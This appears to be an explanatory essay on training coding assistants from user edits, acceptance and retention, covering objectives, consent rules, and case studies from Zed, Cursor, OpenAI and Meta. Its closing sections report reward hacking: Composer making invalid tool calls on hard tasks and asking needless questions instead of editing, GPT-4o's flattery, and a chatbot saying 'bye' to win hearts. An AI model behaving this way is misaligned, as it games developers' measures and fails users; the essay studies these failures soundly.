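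Zed's filter works better when the user relied on information the model couldn't see. If nothing in the context suggests keeping the records, every sample may be some form of DELETE. The closest sample is then far from the settled text, so Zed drops the example. Echo would train the model to write a `deleted_at` column whether or not the context contains one. Jeong and colleagues found the same fault in clinical notes, where models trained on doctors' unfiltered edits produced more unsupported content. A target that a model generated from the original context is less likely to depend on facts missing from it, although models can also make things up.

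This safety limits how much the model can learn. The chance that at least one of 50 samples matches an answer with probability p is

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

If p is 10%, the chance is over 99%. At 1% it is 39%, and at 0.1% it is 5%. The real chances are somewhat better because samples only have to come close. But an edit the model would never generate usually won't pass the filter. In *Echo*'s terms, these are the cases with the most missing knowledge.

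Kunkle expected the almost-right examples to include functions that programmers started using after the model's training data ended. These examples can teach the model a new function if its definition is in the context, where the model can read the name, and Zed does supply the definitions of nearby code. If the name isn't in the context, the closest prediction probably won't contain it either. The filter could still select the example, but the target would lack the new function, so Zed would need to train on the user's text to teach the model that function.

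A model trained on generated targets also picks up the quirks of the model that wrote them. Zed found that an early version of Zeta2 tended to delete characters the user had just typed, and traced this to the stronger model that generated the targets, which treated half-typed code as something to clean up. Training on users' final text is unlikely to cause this fault, since that text includes what the users went on to write.

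A developer could combine the methods by using the samples to decide which examples to keep and then training on the user's text, cut to length. This would remove most changes of intent and still teach exact names, but it would admit more noise than Zed wants. Neither company has published a comparison of the two targets on the same logs. Only Echo has results from live use, but the two methods suit different data. The user's text is the better target when the context contains everything needed to predict it, and a filter is more useful when the context often lacks some of that information.

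### Consent and private code

These pipelines start with a company recording what people type at work. Zed's *Feedback and Training Data* sets three conditions for collecting data to train the editor's prediction model. The user must turn collection on, the project must contain an open-source licence file, and the file the data comes from must not be on an exclusion list that covers private keys and similar secrets. If all three hold, Zed may collect code around the cursor, recent edits, the model's prediction, error reports, and the project's web address and revision. Zed removes access tokens, user IDs and email addresses before adding an example to the training set. Sharing is off by default for business accounts, and their administrators can stop members from turning it on.

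The settled-region code saves text only where the same permission allows the editor to collect data. According to Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up*, the company gathered nearly 100,000 examples this way for Zeta2. It released the model but kept the data private because users had agreed to let it train on their data but not publish it.

These rules still allow a useful dataset, but they exclude most of what *Echo* values. Dong and colleagues hope to reach "unpublished" knowledge kept in firms' private projects, such as the audit rule. A programmer who fixed the DELETE in a firm's private code could not contribute that fix to Zed's training set.

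Dong and colleagues say that extraction from live sessions requires "rigorous de-identification and anonymization" to protect privacy and proprietary logic. Their pipeline filters out credentials and personal data, but they describe no method for protecting proprietary logic and no procedure for asking users' consent. Their logs came from developers at Tencent Cloud, and they also deployed the model to outside users. Removing names and passwords from code doesn't hide how a firm calculates its prices. If the model needs to learn the firm's pricing rule, filtering out the rule would protect it but also keep the model from learning it. A company that trains a model only for its own staff largely avoids this problem, because the rule stays inside the firm.

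The larger coding tools set different limits on the user data they collect for training. GitHub's opt-out rule for Copilot covers the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans but not Business and Enterprise, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The news site The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* adds that the data include file names and project structure, and that earlier opt-outs remain valid. GitHub can share the data with Microsoft but not outside model providers.

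Cursor's terms of September 2026 rule out training on users' content unless they have "explicitly agreed", according to a copy archived by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' legal documents. An October version of its privacy policy, also archived there, makes an exception for content flagged for security review. The rule's reach depends on what counts as agreement. An earlier page, ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026), quotes Cursor as saying that it may store and train on prompts, code and editor actions if the user turns off "Privacy Mode". A developer needs editor actions to reconstruct a correction, so this setting can determine whether a user's corrections become training data.

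Consent rules also affect which corrections are available for training. An opt-in dataset overrepresents people who like to share. GitHub's opt-out rule brings in many more individuals but leaves out its business customers, whose programmers are among the users most likely to be held responsible for the result and to know rules that no public code contains.

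## One edit read as a demonstration, a preference and a cost

A trainer can use the programmer's correction as a demonstration to imitate, a preference pair or a cost to reduce. Misra and colleagues compared all three methods mathematically and tested the first two on simulated users. Neither was reliably better, and in one case training on preferences left users with more editing to do than no training.

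### Three objectives

Suppose again that the model chooses among three commands. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the DELETE, 0.3 to an UPDATE that sets a flag, and 0.1 to the user's UPDATE, which records the date.

The SFT loss on the user's version is −log π(y′ | x), where π is the model being trained. Here the loss is 2.3. If training raised the probability of the user's UPDATE to 0.74 and lowered that of the DELETE to 0.22, the loss would fall to 0.3.

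DPO uses both commands:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and β sets how much a departure from it counts. At the start the two models agree, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. After the same change in probabilities, the user's UPDATE is 7.4 times as probable as under the frozen copy (a log-ratio of +2), and the DELETE is 0.37 times as probable (a log-ratio of −1). With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3 and the loss falls to about 0.55.

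The two objectives push the model's scores in different patterns at the first step:

| Command | Probability before training | Push from SFT | Push from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELETE | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.05 |
| UPDATE that sets a flag | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| UPDATE that stamps the date | 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.05 |

DPO's updates are small because β scales them, but a higher learning rate can make up for that. Which scores DPO changes matters more than the size of the changes. It lowers only the score of the command the user rejected, so the flag keeps its score. If the user keeps the proposal, the two terms in the DPO formula cancel and the model learns nothing from DPO, while SFT makes the proposal more probable.

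The third objective starts from the edit cost. The programmer made 6 word-level edits to a command of 7 words, which gives a cost of 6/7, or 0.86. A trainer fits a second model to predict this cost, c(x, y), from the context and the proposal, and then uses reinforcement learning to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[c(x, y)] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own outputs, so the second term penalizes departures from the frozen copy. The policy that minimizes the whole expression is

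$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x, y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the programmer edits every draft into the UPDATE that stamps the date. The DELETE then has an edit cost of 0.86, the flag has a cost of 0.2 because two of its ten words change, and the programmer's own command has a cost of 0. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy writes the programmer's command 71% of the time, the flag 29% and the DELETE less than 0.1%. With β = 1, it still writes the DELETE 42% of the time.

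Edit cost measures effort and can be a poor guide to harm. If the agent had written `'active'` where the user wanted `'inactive'`, the edit cost would have been only 0.14, but the command would have erased the wrong accounts.

A learned cost can also be wrong about outputs that never appeared in the log, and an agent trained with reinforcement learning tends to exploit such errors. Misra and colleagues guard against this in their theory by assigning each output the highest cost that any model consistent with the data would predict. This third method is impractical to compute for a language model, and they did not run it.

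### A model of how people edit

To compare the methods, Misra and colleagues need a model of the user. They write q(y′ | x, y) for the probability that a user who sees the proposal y ends up with y′. They then assume that for any two outputs

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

They call this the *balance equation*. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy in the example favours the user's UPDATE over the DELETE by about 880 to 1, so users would have to be about 880 times as likely to change the DELETE into that UPDATE as to do the reverse.

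This assumption lets a trainer treat edits as ordinary preference data. A log can contain the same two commands in two ways, because the agent may write y and the user change it to y′, or the agent may write y′ and the user change it to y. The share of cases in which y′ is the final version is

$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, q(y \mid y')}$$

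with x left out for brevity. The balance equation allows the substitution of π\* for q, and the formula for π\* then makes π_ref cancel:

$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma\left(\frac{c(x, y) - c(x, y')}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard preference model used in DPO, with the negative edit cost as the score. A cost difference of 0.86 gives the lower-cost output a 70% probability of being preferred when β = 1, and more than 99.9% when β = 0.1.

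The balance equation is an odd description of people, though. A programmer who always replaces the DELETE and never changes an UPDATE back violates it, because that makes the left side infinite while the right side stays finite. Users who satisfy it must sometimes make a good draft worse. Misra and colleagues give an example of such a user. With three possible answers, that user might write the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, whatever the draft was. Shown the best answer, the user would then replace it with a worse one 20% of the time.

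The ideal policy also depends on the deployed model through π_ref, so if a developer deployed a different model, users would generally have to change their habits for the equation to keep holding. When the equation fails, an edit can still show which of two outputs the user prefers, but the strength of preference that DPO infers may not match the edit costs.

The balance equation also has a consequence for imitation. Misra and colleagues measure how far apart two policies are by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities they give to each output. It runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no outputs in common. They also assume that from any draft, the user produces the ideal answer with a probability of at least γ. Their *contraction lemma* then states that

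$$\text{distance(edited outputs, ideal)} \le (1 - \gamma) \times \text{distance(model, ideal)}$$

Suppose the model is 0.6 from the ideal, about the same distance as in the example with β = 0.1. If users reach the ideal answer with probability at least 0.7, the edited outputs are at most 0.18 from the ideal. If that probability is 0.1, they may be 0.54 away.

The proof has two steps. First, the balance equation implies that if the model already followed the ideal policy, users' edits would leave the overall distribution of answers unchanged. Second, at least a share γ of edits ends at the ideal answer regardless of the draft, so a bad draft can affect only the remaining 1 − γ.

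A developer could also train on the edits, deploy the new model and collect more edits. With unlimited data in each round, two rounds would reduce the distance from 0.6 to below 0.1 when γ is 0.7. When γ is 0.1, the lemma guarantees a distance below 0.1 only after 18 rounds.

### When each method needs least data

Misra and colleagues prove a theorem for each method about how many edits are enough to get close to the ideal policy.

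SFT learns to reproduce the edited outputs, which may still fall short of the ideal. The theorem for SFT therefore includes an error that more data can't remove, which grows with (1 − γ) times the model's distance from the ideal. SFT is the best choice when this error is tolerable, either because users usually correct the output fully or because the model is already good.

The bound for DPO has no such floor, since an edit only has to improve on the agent's output. It depends on coverage, which is how well the pairs in the log represent the comparisons that matter for the trained model. A log with only DELETEs and the user's UPDATEs, for example, gives no information about the flag. The bound also grows steeply if training can move the model far from the frozen copy, because this allows large margins, and edits give little information about how large those should be. Raising the margin from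 5 to 6 changes the predicted preference only from 99.3% to 99.8%.

Reinforcement learning on a learned cost needs a deployed model that already produces good answers fairly often, because the cost model learns only from answers the agent proposed. If there is one ideal answer and the agent gives it with probability p, the bound contains a factor of 1/p, which is 10 when p is 10% and 1,000 when p is 0.1%. The cost must also be a simple function of the text. If it is, the method can need the least data when users' edits stop short of the ideal answer and the preference pairs have poor coverage.

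All three theorems give an amount of data that is sufficient, but a method may need much less. They also depend on quantities, such as γ, that a developer can't read directly from a log.

### Tests with simulated users

The experiments used two tasks that Gao and colleagues designed for PRELUDE, summarizing articles and writing emails from notes. Each type of source document had a hidden list of preferences, such as bullet points and brevity for one type and a question-and-answer format for another. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the drafts, and Qwen3 32B, which was given the list, simulated the user.

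Misra and colleagues created two kinds of user. A *strong* user edited the draft to satisfy every preference on the list, while a *weak* user satisfied only a few, picked at random. The same ideal text would satisfy both, but a weak user's edit leaves the draft further from it. For each kind of user, they collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. They had each trained model write 200 texts for a strong user, and repeated the test with three random seeds.

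The table shows the average edit cost. It can exceed 1 because a user may insert more words than the draft contained.

| Training | Summaries, strong users' edits | Summaries, weak users' edits | Emails, strong users' edits | Emails, weak users' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
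| Switching among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

SFT on weak users' summaries barely lowered the cost, from 0.9445 to 0.9304. This drop is much smaller than the standard deviation of SFT's results across seeds, which was 0.19. The theory predicts little improvement when users stop editing well before the summary is ideal.

DPO on strong users' summaries raised the cost by 14% compared with no training. This might be due to a known fault of DPO, which is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs, so it can fall even while the preferred output becomes less probable. Suppose the user's UPDATE fell from 0.1 to 0.05 and the DELETE from 0.6 to 0.01. The loss would be 0.54, slightly better than the 0.55 in the earlier calculation, where the user's UPDATE rose to 0.74, but the model would then set the flag 94% of the time.

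This can't happen if each command has a separate score, but in a language model all outputs share the same parameters. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the effect *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When they trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more probable. When they used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Their theory and experiments show that the effect is strongest when the model represents the two outputs similarly. This is a concern for training on corrections, because a user's edit usually keeps most of the draft.

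But DPO failed with the strong users, whose pairs should be less similar because they change more of a draft than weak users do. Other problems may have contributed to the failure. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so Misra and colleagues cut off every method's outputs where the repetition began. They also chose training settings by the probability each model assigned to a held-out set of edits, which may not predict how much editing the model's own drafts will need.

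The theory suggests using SFT with strong users and DPO with weak ones. The results on summaries fit this, but on emails DPO did better than SFT with both kinds of user. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen as the test user, SFT and DPO were almost level on weak users' summaries, at 0.77 and 0.78. On strong users' summaries, DPO again did worse than no training, so that failure was not limited to one simulated user.

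These users also had no facts the agent lacked. Each edit applied a written style preference, and nobody was tired, in a hurry or responsible for the result. The experiments therefore test whether a model can learn style preferences from edits, but not whether it can learn something like the audit rule.

### Combining the objectives

One way to combine the methods is to add the losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

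The number λ sets the weight of the SFT loss. On strong users' summaries, the combination lowered the cost to 0.21, far below either method alone, probably because the SFT term directly rewards a higher probability for y′, which counteracts likelihood displacement. On weak users' emails, the combination hardly improved on the untrained model, which Misra and colleagues suspect was due to a poor choice of λ.

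Razin and colleagues found that adding an SFT term was less effective than removing the most similar pairs from the data. With corrections, removing such pairs might discard small, precise repairs, such as inserting a missing "not", which are among the most useful.

The other way is to keep the models separate and learn during use which one needs the least editing. Misra and colleagues treat this as a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, in which a program must try several options while losing as little as possible on the bad ones. In round t, it picks the model with the lowest value of

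$$\bar{c} - \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

where c̄ is the model's average edit cost so far, N is how often the program has used it, and α sets how much to explore. After 100 rounds, a model used 10 times gets a deduction of 0.68α and one used 80 times gets 0.24α, so the program returns now and then to models it has rarely tried.

The switching program can adapt to new users without retraining, but people have to correct bad drafts while it explores. Misra and colleagues report that it had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method, at 0.159, but adding the losses gave nearly the same gap, at 0.161. The results are also noisy. On strong users' emails, the switching program had a slightly higher cost than any of the three models it was choosing from, which can only be chance.

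### Edits by real translators

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, ran a similar comparison on edits by people. They had 7,000 machine translations from English into German and 9,290 into Russian, each with a corrected version. Their preference method, IPO, resembles DPO but aims for a fixed gap between the two outputs, where DPO always rewards a larger one. They scored the results with an automatic measure of translation quality:

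| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| SFT | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Preferences only | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| SFT and preferences together | 97.5 | 93.7 |
| SFT first, then preferences | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| SFT first, then both together | 97.6 | 94.8 |

The model could already translate into German, and the methods differed little there. In Russian, it often translated the instructions instead of the text. SFT fixed this, but preference training alone did not, because it changes the relative probability of two translations and can leave both improbable. People had also left 56.7% of the Russian drafts unchanged, and those examples contain no preference to learn from.

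In both languages, SFT followed by training on both losses gave the highest score, above that of the human corrections (97.0 and 93.8). Another model assigned the scores, though, so they don't show that readers would prefer the result. The drafts also came from other translation systems, whereas a deployed agent would learn from corrections to its own drafts.

It may be possible to restrict training to the edited passage. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) applies the SFT loss only to the replacement text, with the text before it as context. The paper also describes a DPO version, which would make the original passage less probable at the same point, but leaves comparing the two for future work.

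### Learning from any improvement

*Coactive learning*, the approach that Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced, makes no use of the balance equation. Its guarantee depends only on α, the share of the possible improvement that users achieve, and on the slack ξ for edits that fall short. The theory measures *regret*, the gap in quality between the best possible output and the system's proposal. If quality is a weighted sum of features of the output, the average regret over T rounds obeys

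$$\text{average regret} \le \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t + \frac{2B\lVert w\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

B limits the size of the features and ‖w‖ is the size of the user's weights. The second term halves when the number of rounds quadruples. A smaller α raises the whole bound but doesn't change the rate at which this term shrinks. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general, even if the user always returns the best answer. Their proof uses contexts with nothing in common, so feedback on one doesn't help with the next.

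Tucker and colleagues extended the guarantee to language models by replacing the second term with the errors of whatever method learns from the pairs. The guarantee then depends on how well that method learns, and they don't expect a simple formula for large neural networks. In their algorithm, CoRLL, the model drafts a text, the user improves it, and DPO updates the model on the resulting pairs before the model drafts more.

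They tested CoRLL with a second language model as the user. In one version, this "expert" wrote several alternatives, and the program returned the worst one that still beat the draft. In another, the expert rewrote only the last 5 to 20 tokens. The model improved in both. For comparison, Tucker and colleagues also trained on ordinary preference pairs, for which the expert chose between two of the model's own drafts. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model beat the original:

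| Task | Minimal improvements | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (7 billion parameters) | 67% | 56% |
| Helpful answers (13 billion parameters) | 59% | 54% |

The comparison favours corrections because the expert could add text that the model would not have written. That advantage is realistic, since users can do the same.

CoRLL's results hardly changed even when, by the end of training, the supposed improvement was worse than the draft in over 35% of summaries and 45% of answers. These edits were probably only slightly worse, because they occurred when the expert could no longer improve on the draft and the program returned its best alternative. Users who overlook an error or paste in the wrong block could do more damage.

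DPO worked here without an added SFT loss, unlike in Misra and colleagues' test on strong users' summaries. One possible reason is that CoRLL keeps collecting edits to the current model's drafts, while Misra and colleagues trained repeatedly on edits to the original model's drafts.

### Describing a user's taste in words

PRELUDE's algorithm, CIPHER, changes only the prompt. It keeps a list of past contexts, each with a written description of what the user wanted there. For a new request, it works as follows:

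1. It finds the most similar past contexts and has a language model merge their descriptions into one.
2. It adds the result to the prompt, and the agent writes a draft.
3. If the user changes very little, it stores the description it used.
4. If the user changes more, it asks the language model to explain the edit and stores that explanation.

After the programmer's correction, the stored description might be "mark accounts as deleted instead of erasing them". A description like this can state a rule directly, while SFT shows the model only the rule's result. But the language model has to guess the reason for the edit. It could infer that the programmer wanted to be able to undo the deletion, which would lead to different choices later.

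Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds, with GPT-4 as both agent and user. The figures are total tokens edited:

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all contexts, updated each round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits in the prompt (best version) | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER (best version) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

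CIPHER cut editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Using a single description of the user's preferences for all contexts made the summaries worse than not learning at all, because this user wanted news retold for young children but encyclopedia articles in bullet points.

In a small human evaluation, seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the best rival method's in 73% of them. Three others edited 20 summaries to fit preferences the researchers gave them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of summaries written with direct access to those preferences. Neither test shows whether CIPHER can learn people's own preferences.

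Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, found several weaknesses in the test. Some of the hidden preferences match what a language model does anyway, and "short", "brief" or "concise" appears in four of the five lists for summaries. The user either accepts a draft or edits it, so an adequate draft can score as well as an excellent one. Edit distance also depends on chance, because two texts that follow the same preferences can use very different words. The correlation between edit distance and the accuracy of the inferred preferences was only −0.43, where −1 would mean that more accurate preferences always went with fewer edits. These problems also weaken Misra and colleagues' results, which use the same tasks and measure.

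Their own method, PROSE, learns from texts that the user writes without seeing a draft, which also avoids anchoring. It writes a text from its current description, compares the result with the user's text, and revises the description up to five times. It then drops any preference that the user's earlier texts don't support. On a scale from 0 for no preferences to 100 for the true ones, the results were:

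| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| CIPHER, adapted to learn from whole texts | 40 |
| The same approach with better prompts | 61 |
| PROSE | 73 |
| The user's past texts in the prompt | 84 |
| PROSE and past texts together | 88 |

Most of PROSE's lead over CIPHER came from better prompts. On average, the user's past texts worked better than any description, but PROSE's prompts needed only about a tenth as many tokens, and users can read and change a description. A simpler version of PROSE that read the user's text alone scored about 4 points lower than one that compared it with the agent's attempt, which gives a rough idea of how much the attempt adds.

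### One user's taste or everyone's

Misra and colleagues' methods can be applied to one person's edits or to everyone's, but pooling the edits changes what the model learns. Suppose 70% of firms must keep the records of inactive accounts and 30% must erase them, and the agent can't tell from the context which kind of firm is asking. The agent always proposes the DELETE, and each programmer makes the right correction for their firm.

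SFT teaches the model to write the UPDATE 70% of the time and the DELETE 30%, whoever is asking. If it samples its answers at those rates, it will be right in 58% of cases, compared with 70% if it always wrote the UPDATE.

DPO learns only from the programmers who changed something, and all of them preferred the UPDATE. It would push the agent toward the UPDATE even if only 10% of firms had to keep their records. In Misra and colleagues' theory, opposite edits would correct this. The theory assumes the agent samples its answers at random, so it would sometimes propose the UPDATE, and some users would change it to the DELETE. But Misra and colleagues generated their drafts by always taking the most probable answer. An agent that does this never proposes the UPDATE here, so no one can make the opposite edit.

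A cost model does account for satisfied users, because an unchanged DELETE has a cost of zero. The DELETE has an average cost of 0.6 across all firms. The UPDATE would average only 0.18, because few firms would need to change it, but the model can't learn this from the log, which contains no proposed UPDATEs.

A model trained with any of the three objectives cannot serve both kinds of firm without more information in the context. A developer could supply that information through descriptions like CIPHER's, training one model on everyone's corrections and including each user's stored description in x during both training and use. If the description includes the firm's duty to keep records for audit, the model can predict the UPDATE from the context, and training on that edit no longer teaches it to keep records for firms that must erase them.

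## Acceptance and retention as rewards

A correction contains a better answer, but users much more often just accept or ignore a suggestion, or keep or delete the resulting code. These actions only indicate how good the answer was. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, for example, users deleted far more of the agents' code than they rewrote.

Each signal carries little information, though. If users accept a quarter of all suggestions, each accept-or-reject decision provides 0.8 bits on average, compared with 32 bits for the 40-token correction in the earlier example. Like any reward, the signal also doesn't show the model what to write instead.

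Scores can still work better than corrections when the context lacks a fact needed to choose the right command. In the earlier example, where 70% of firms needed the UPDATE and 30% the DELETE, a model trained with SFT on everyone's corrections was right only 58% of the time. A model that tries both commands and earns a reward for each acceptance would learn to write the UPDATE every time, which is right in 70% of cases.

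### What the two measures count

The *acceptance rate* is the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. *Retention* is how much of an accepted suggestion is still there after a given time t:

$$\text{acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{suggestions accepted}}{\text{suggestions shown}}, \qquad \text{retention}(t) = \frac{\text{accepted text still present after } t}{\text{text accepted}}$$

Some agents edit files without asking the user to accept each change, so their developers have to measure retention over all the changes the agent proposed. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe Cursor's "Keep Rate" as the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals.

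If the programmer accepts the DELETE and then turns it into the UPDATE, the suggestion still counts as a full success in the acceptance rate. Retention is 71% if measured by word, because five of the seven words survive, but zero if measured by line, because no line survives unchanged. Neither measure distinguishes code that the user checked from code that nobody has looked at since it was accepted.

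### How Cursor trains Tab

An autocomplete tool has to decide when to show a suggestion as well as what to suggest. One solution is a separate filter. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot had one, a small statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If its score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jackson and colleagues wanted Tab itself to learn when to stay silent, and they illustrate the method with a simple reward:

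- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if Tab shows nothing

If the user would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gives an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance gives −0.15. The model therefore gets the most reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

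Training uses a *policy gradient*, which is the reward-weighted update from the 40-step example, averaged over the model's own actions:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s, a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here s is the state of the user's code, and a is the model's action, which can be to show nothing. The formula requires actions drawn from π_θ, the current model.

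Training on data from an old version of the model can make better suggestions less likely. Suppose users accept suggestion A 75% of the time and suggestion B 45% of the time, with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.2. The old version showed A in 10% of cases and B in 90%, and training has since raised A's share to 50%. With fresh data, the average reward is 0.35, and the update to A's score is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.35) = +0.075. In the old data, A is rare and the average reward is 0.23. If the trainer reuses that data without adjustment, the update is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.23 = −0.065, which lowers A's score. A trainer can reweight old data to correct for this, but the estimates get noisier as the current model diverges from the old one.

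Cursor avoids the problem by collecting new data after each update. It needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and gather enough responses for the next step.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

The Tab model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed:

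$$0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$$

Users accepted about 1% more suggestions and rejected far fewer. Cursor didn't give the original acceptance rate. If it was 25%, users accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions the old model showed and rejected 750. In the same situations, the new model would show 790 suggestions, and users would accept 253 and reject 537. That is 28% fewer rejections, and the reduction would be at least 21% whatever the original acceptance rate.

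Better timing could account for almost all of this. If Tab had simply withheld 21% of its old suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, the acceptance rate would have risen by 27%. So the figures don't show whether Tab became better at writing code, though the accepted suggestions may have become longer or more useful.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learns mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues added training on real use because they found it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Each cycle has four steps:

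1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and converts the users' responses into rewards.
2. It calculates how to adjust the model's parameters and applies the changes.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version that Cursor is updating.

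The rewards are noisy because a user may delete a good edit after changing plans or keep a bad one without reading it. Suppose that users keep 80% of edits and one round of training raises this to 80.1%. In a sample of 10,000 edits, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by 0.4 percentage points, which would hide the improvement. In a sample of a million, it moves the rate by only 0.04 points. Cursor therefore needs large batches, and a company with few users would struggle to copy the method.

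In A/B tests, which compare versions on randomly chosen groups of users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to persist in the user's code. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. The gains are small, and Cursor published them without margins of error. Training on real use has not replaced training in simulated environments. *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits a later version's improvements to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

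### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Composer did this in two ways during its training on real use.

The first involved invalid tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained one. Suppose an attempt at a task earns 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. With a 30% chance of success, the expected reward is −0.4. A discarded example has no effect on training, as if its reward were 0, so making an invalid call is better than attempting the task. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

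The other loophole was to ask clarifying questions instead of editing. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits, and a reply with no edit couldn't lose points for bad code, so Composer learned to ask a question whenever an edit looked risky. The reward function never penalized further questions, and the share of replies with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate of edits.

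A flat penalty on questions would have been a poor fix because some questions are useful. In the database task, the agent should ask whether the firm has to keep its records. A reward based on edits gives no credit for that question unless it also counts what the user does after answering.

Cursor deliberately gave Tab a reward of zero for showing no suggestion, so that the model would hold back weak ones. When Composer was trained, broken tool calls and questions accidentally received effectively about the same reward. A developer who scores only some actions is in effect also setting a reward for the rest.

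### When the reward is approval

Chatbots produce less output that developers can check for retention, so developers often use ratings instead. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model days after releasing it, because the new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI made several changes at once, including to the model's memory of past conversations, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed.

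Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

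Meta ran a more controlled experiment. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot, which they do for about one message in a thousand. They trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Three versions of the chatbot differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted:

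| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in response to a greeting. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

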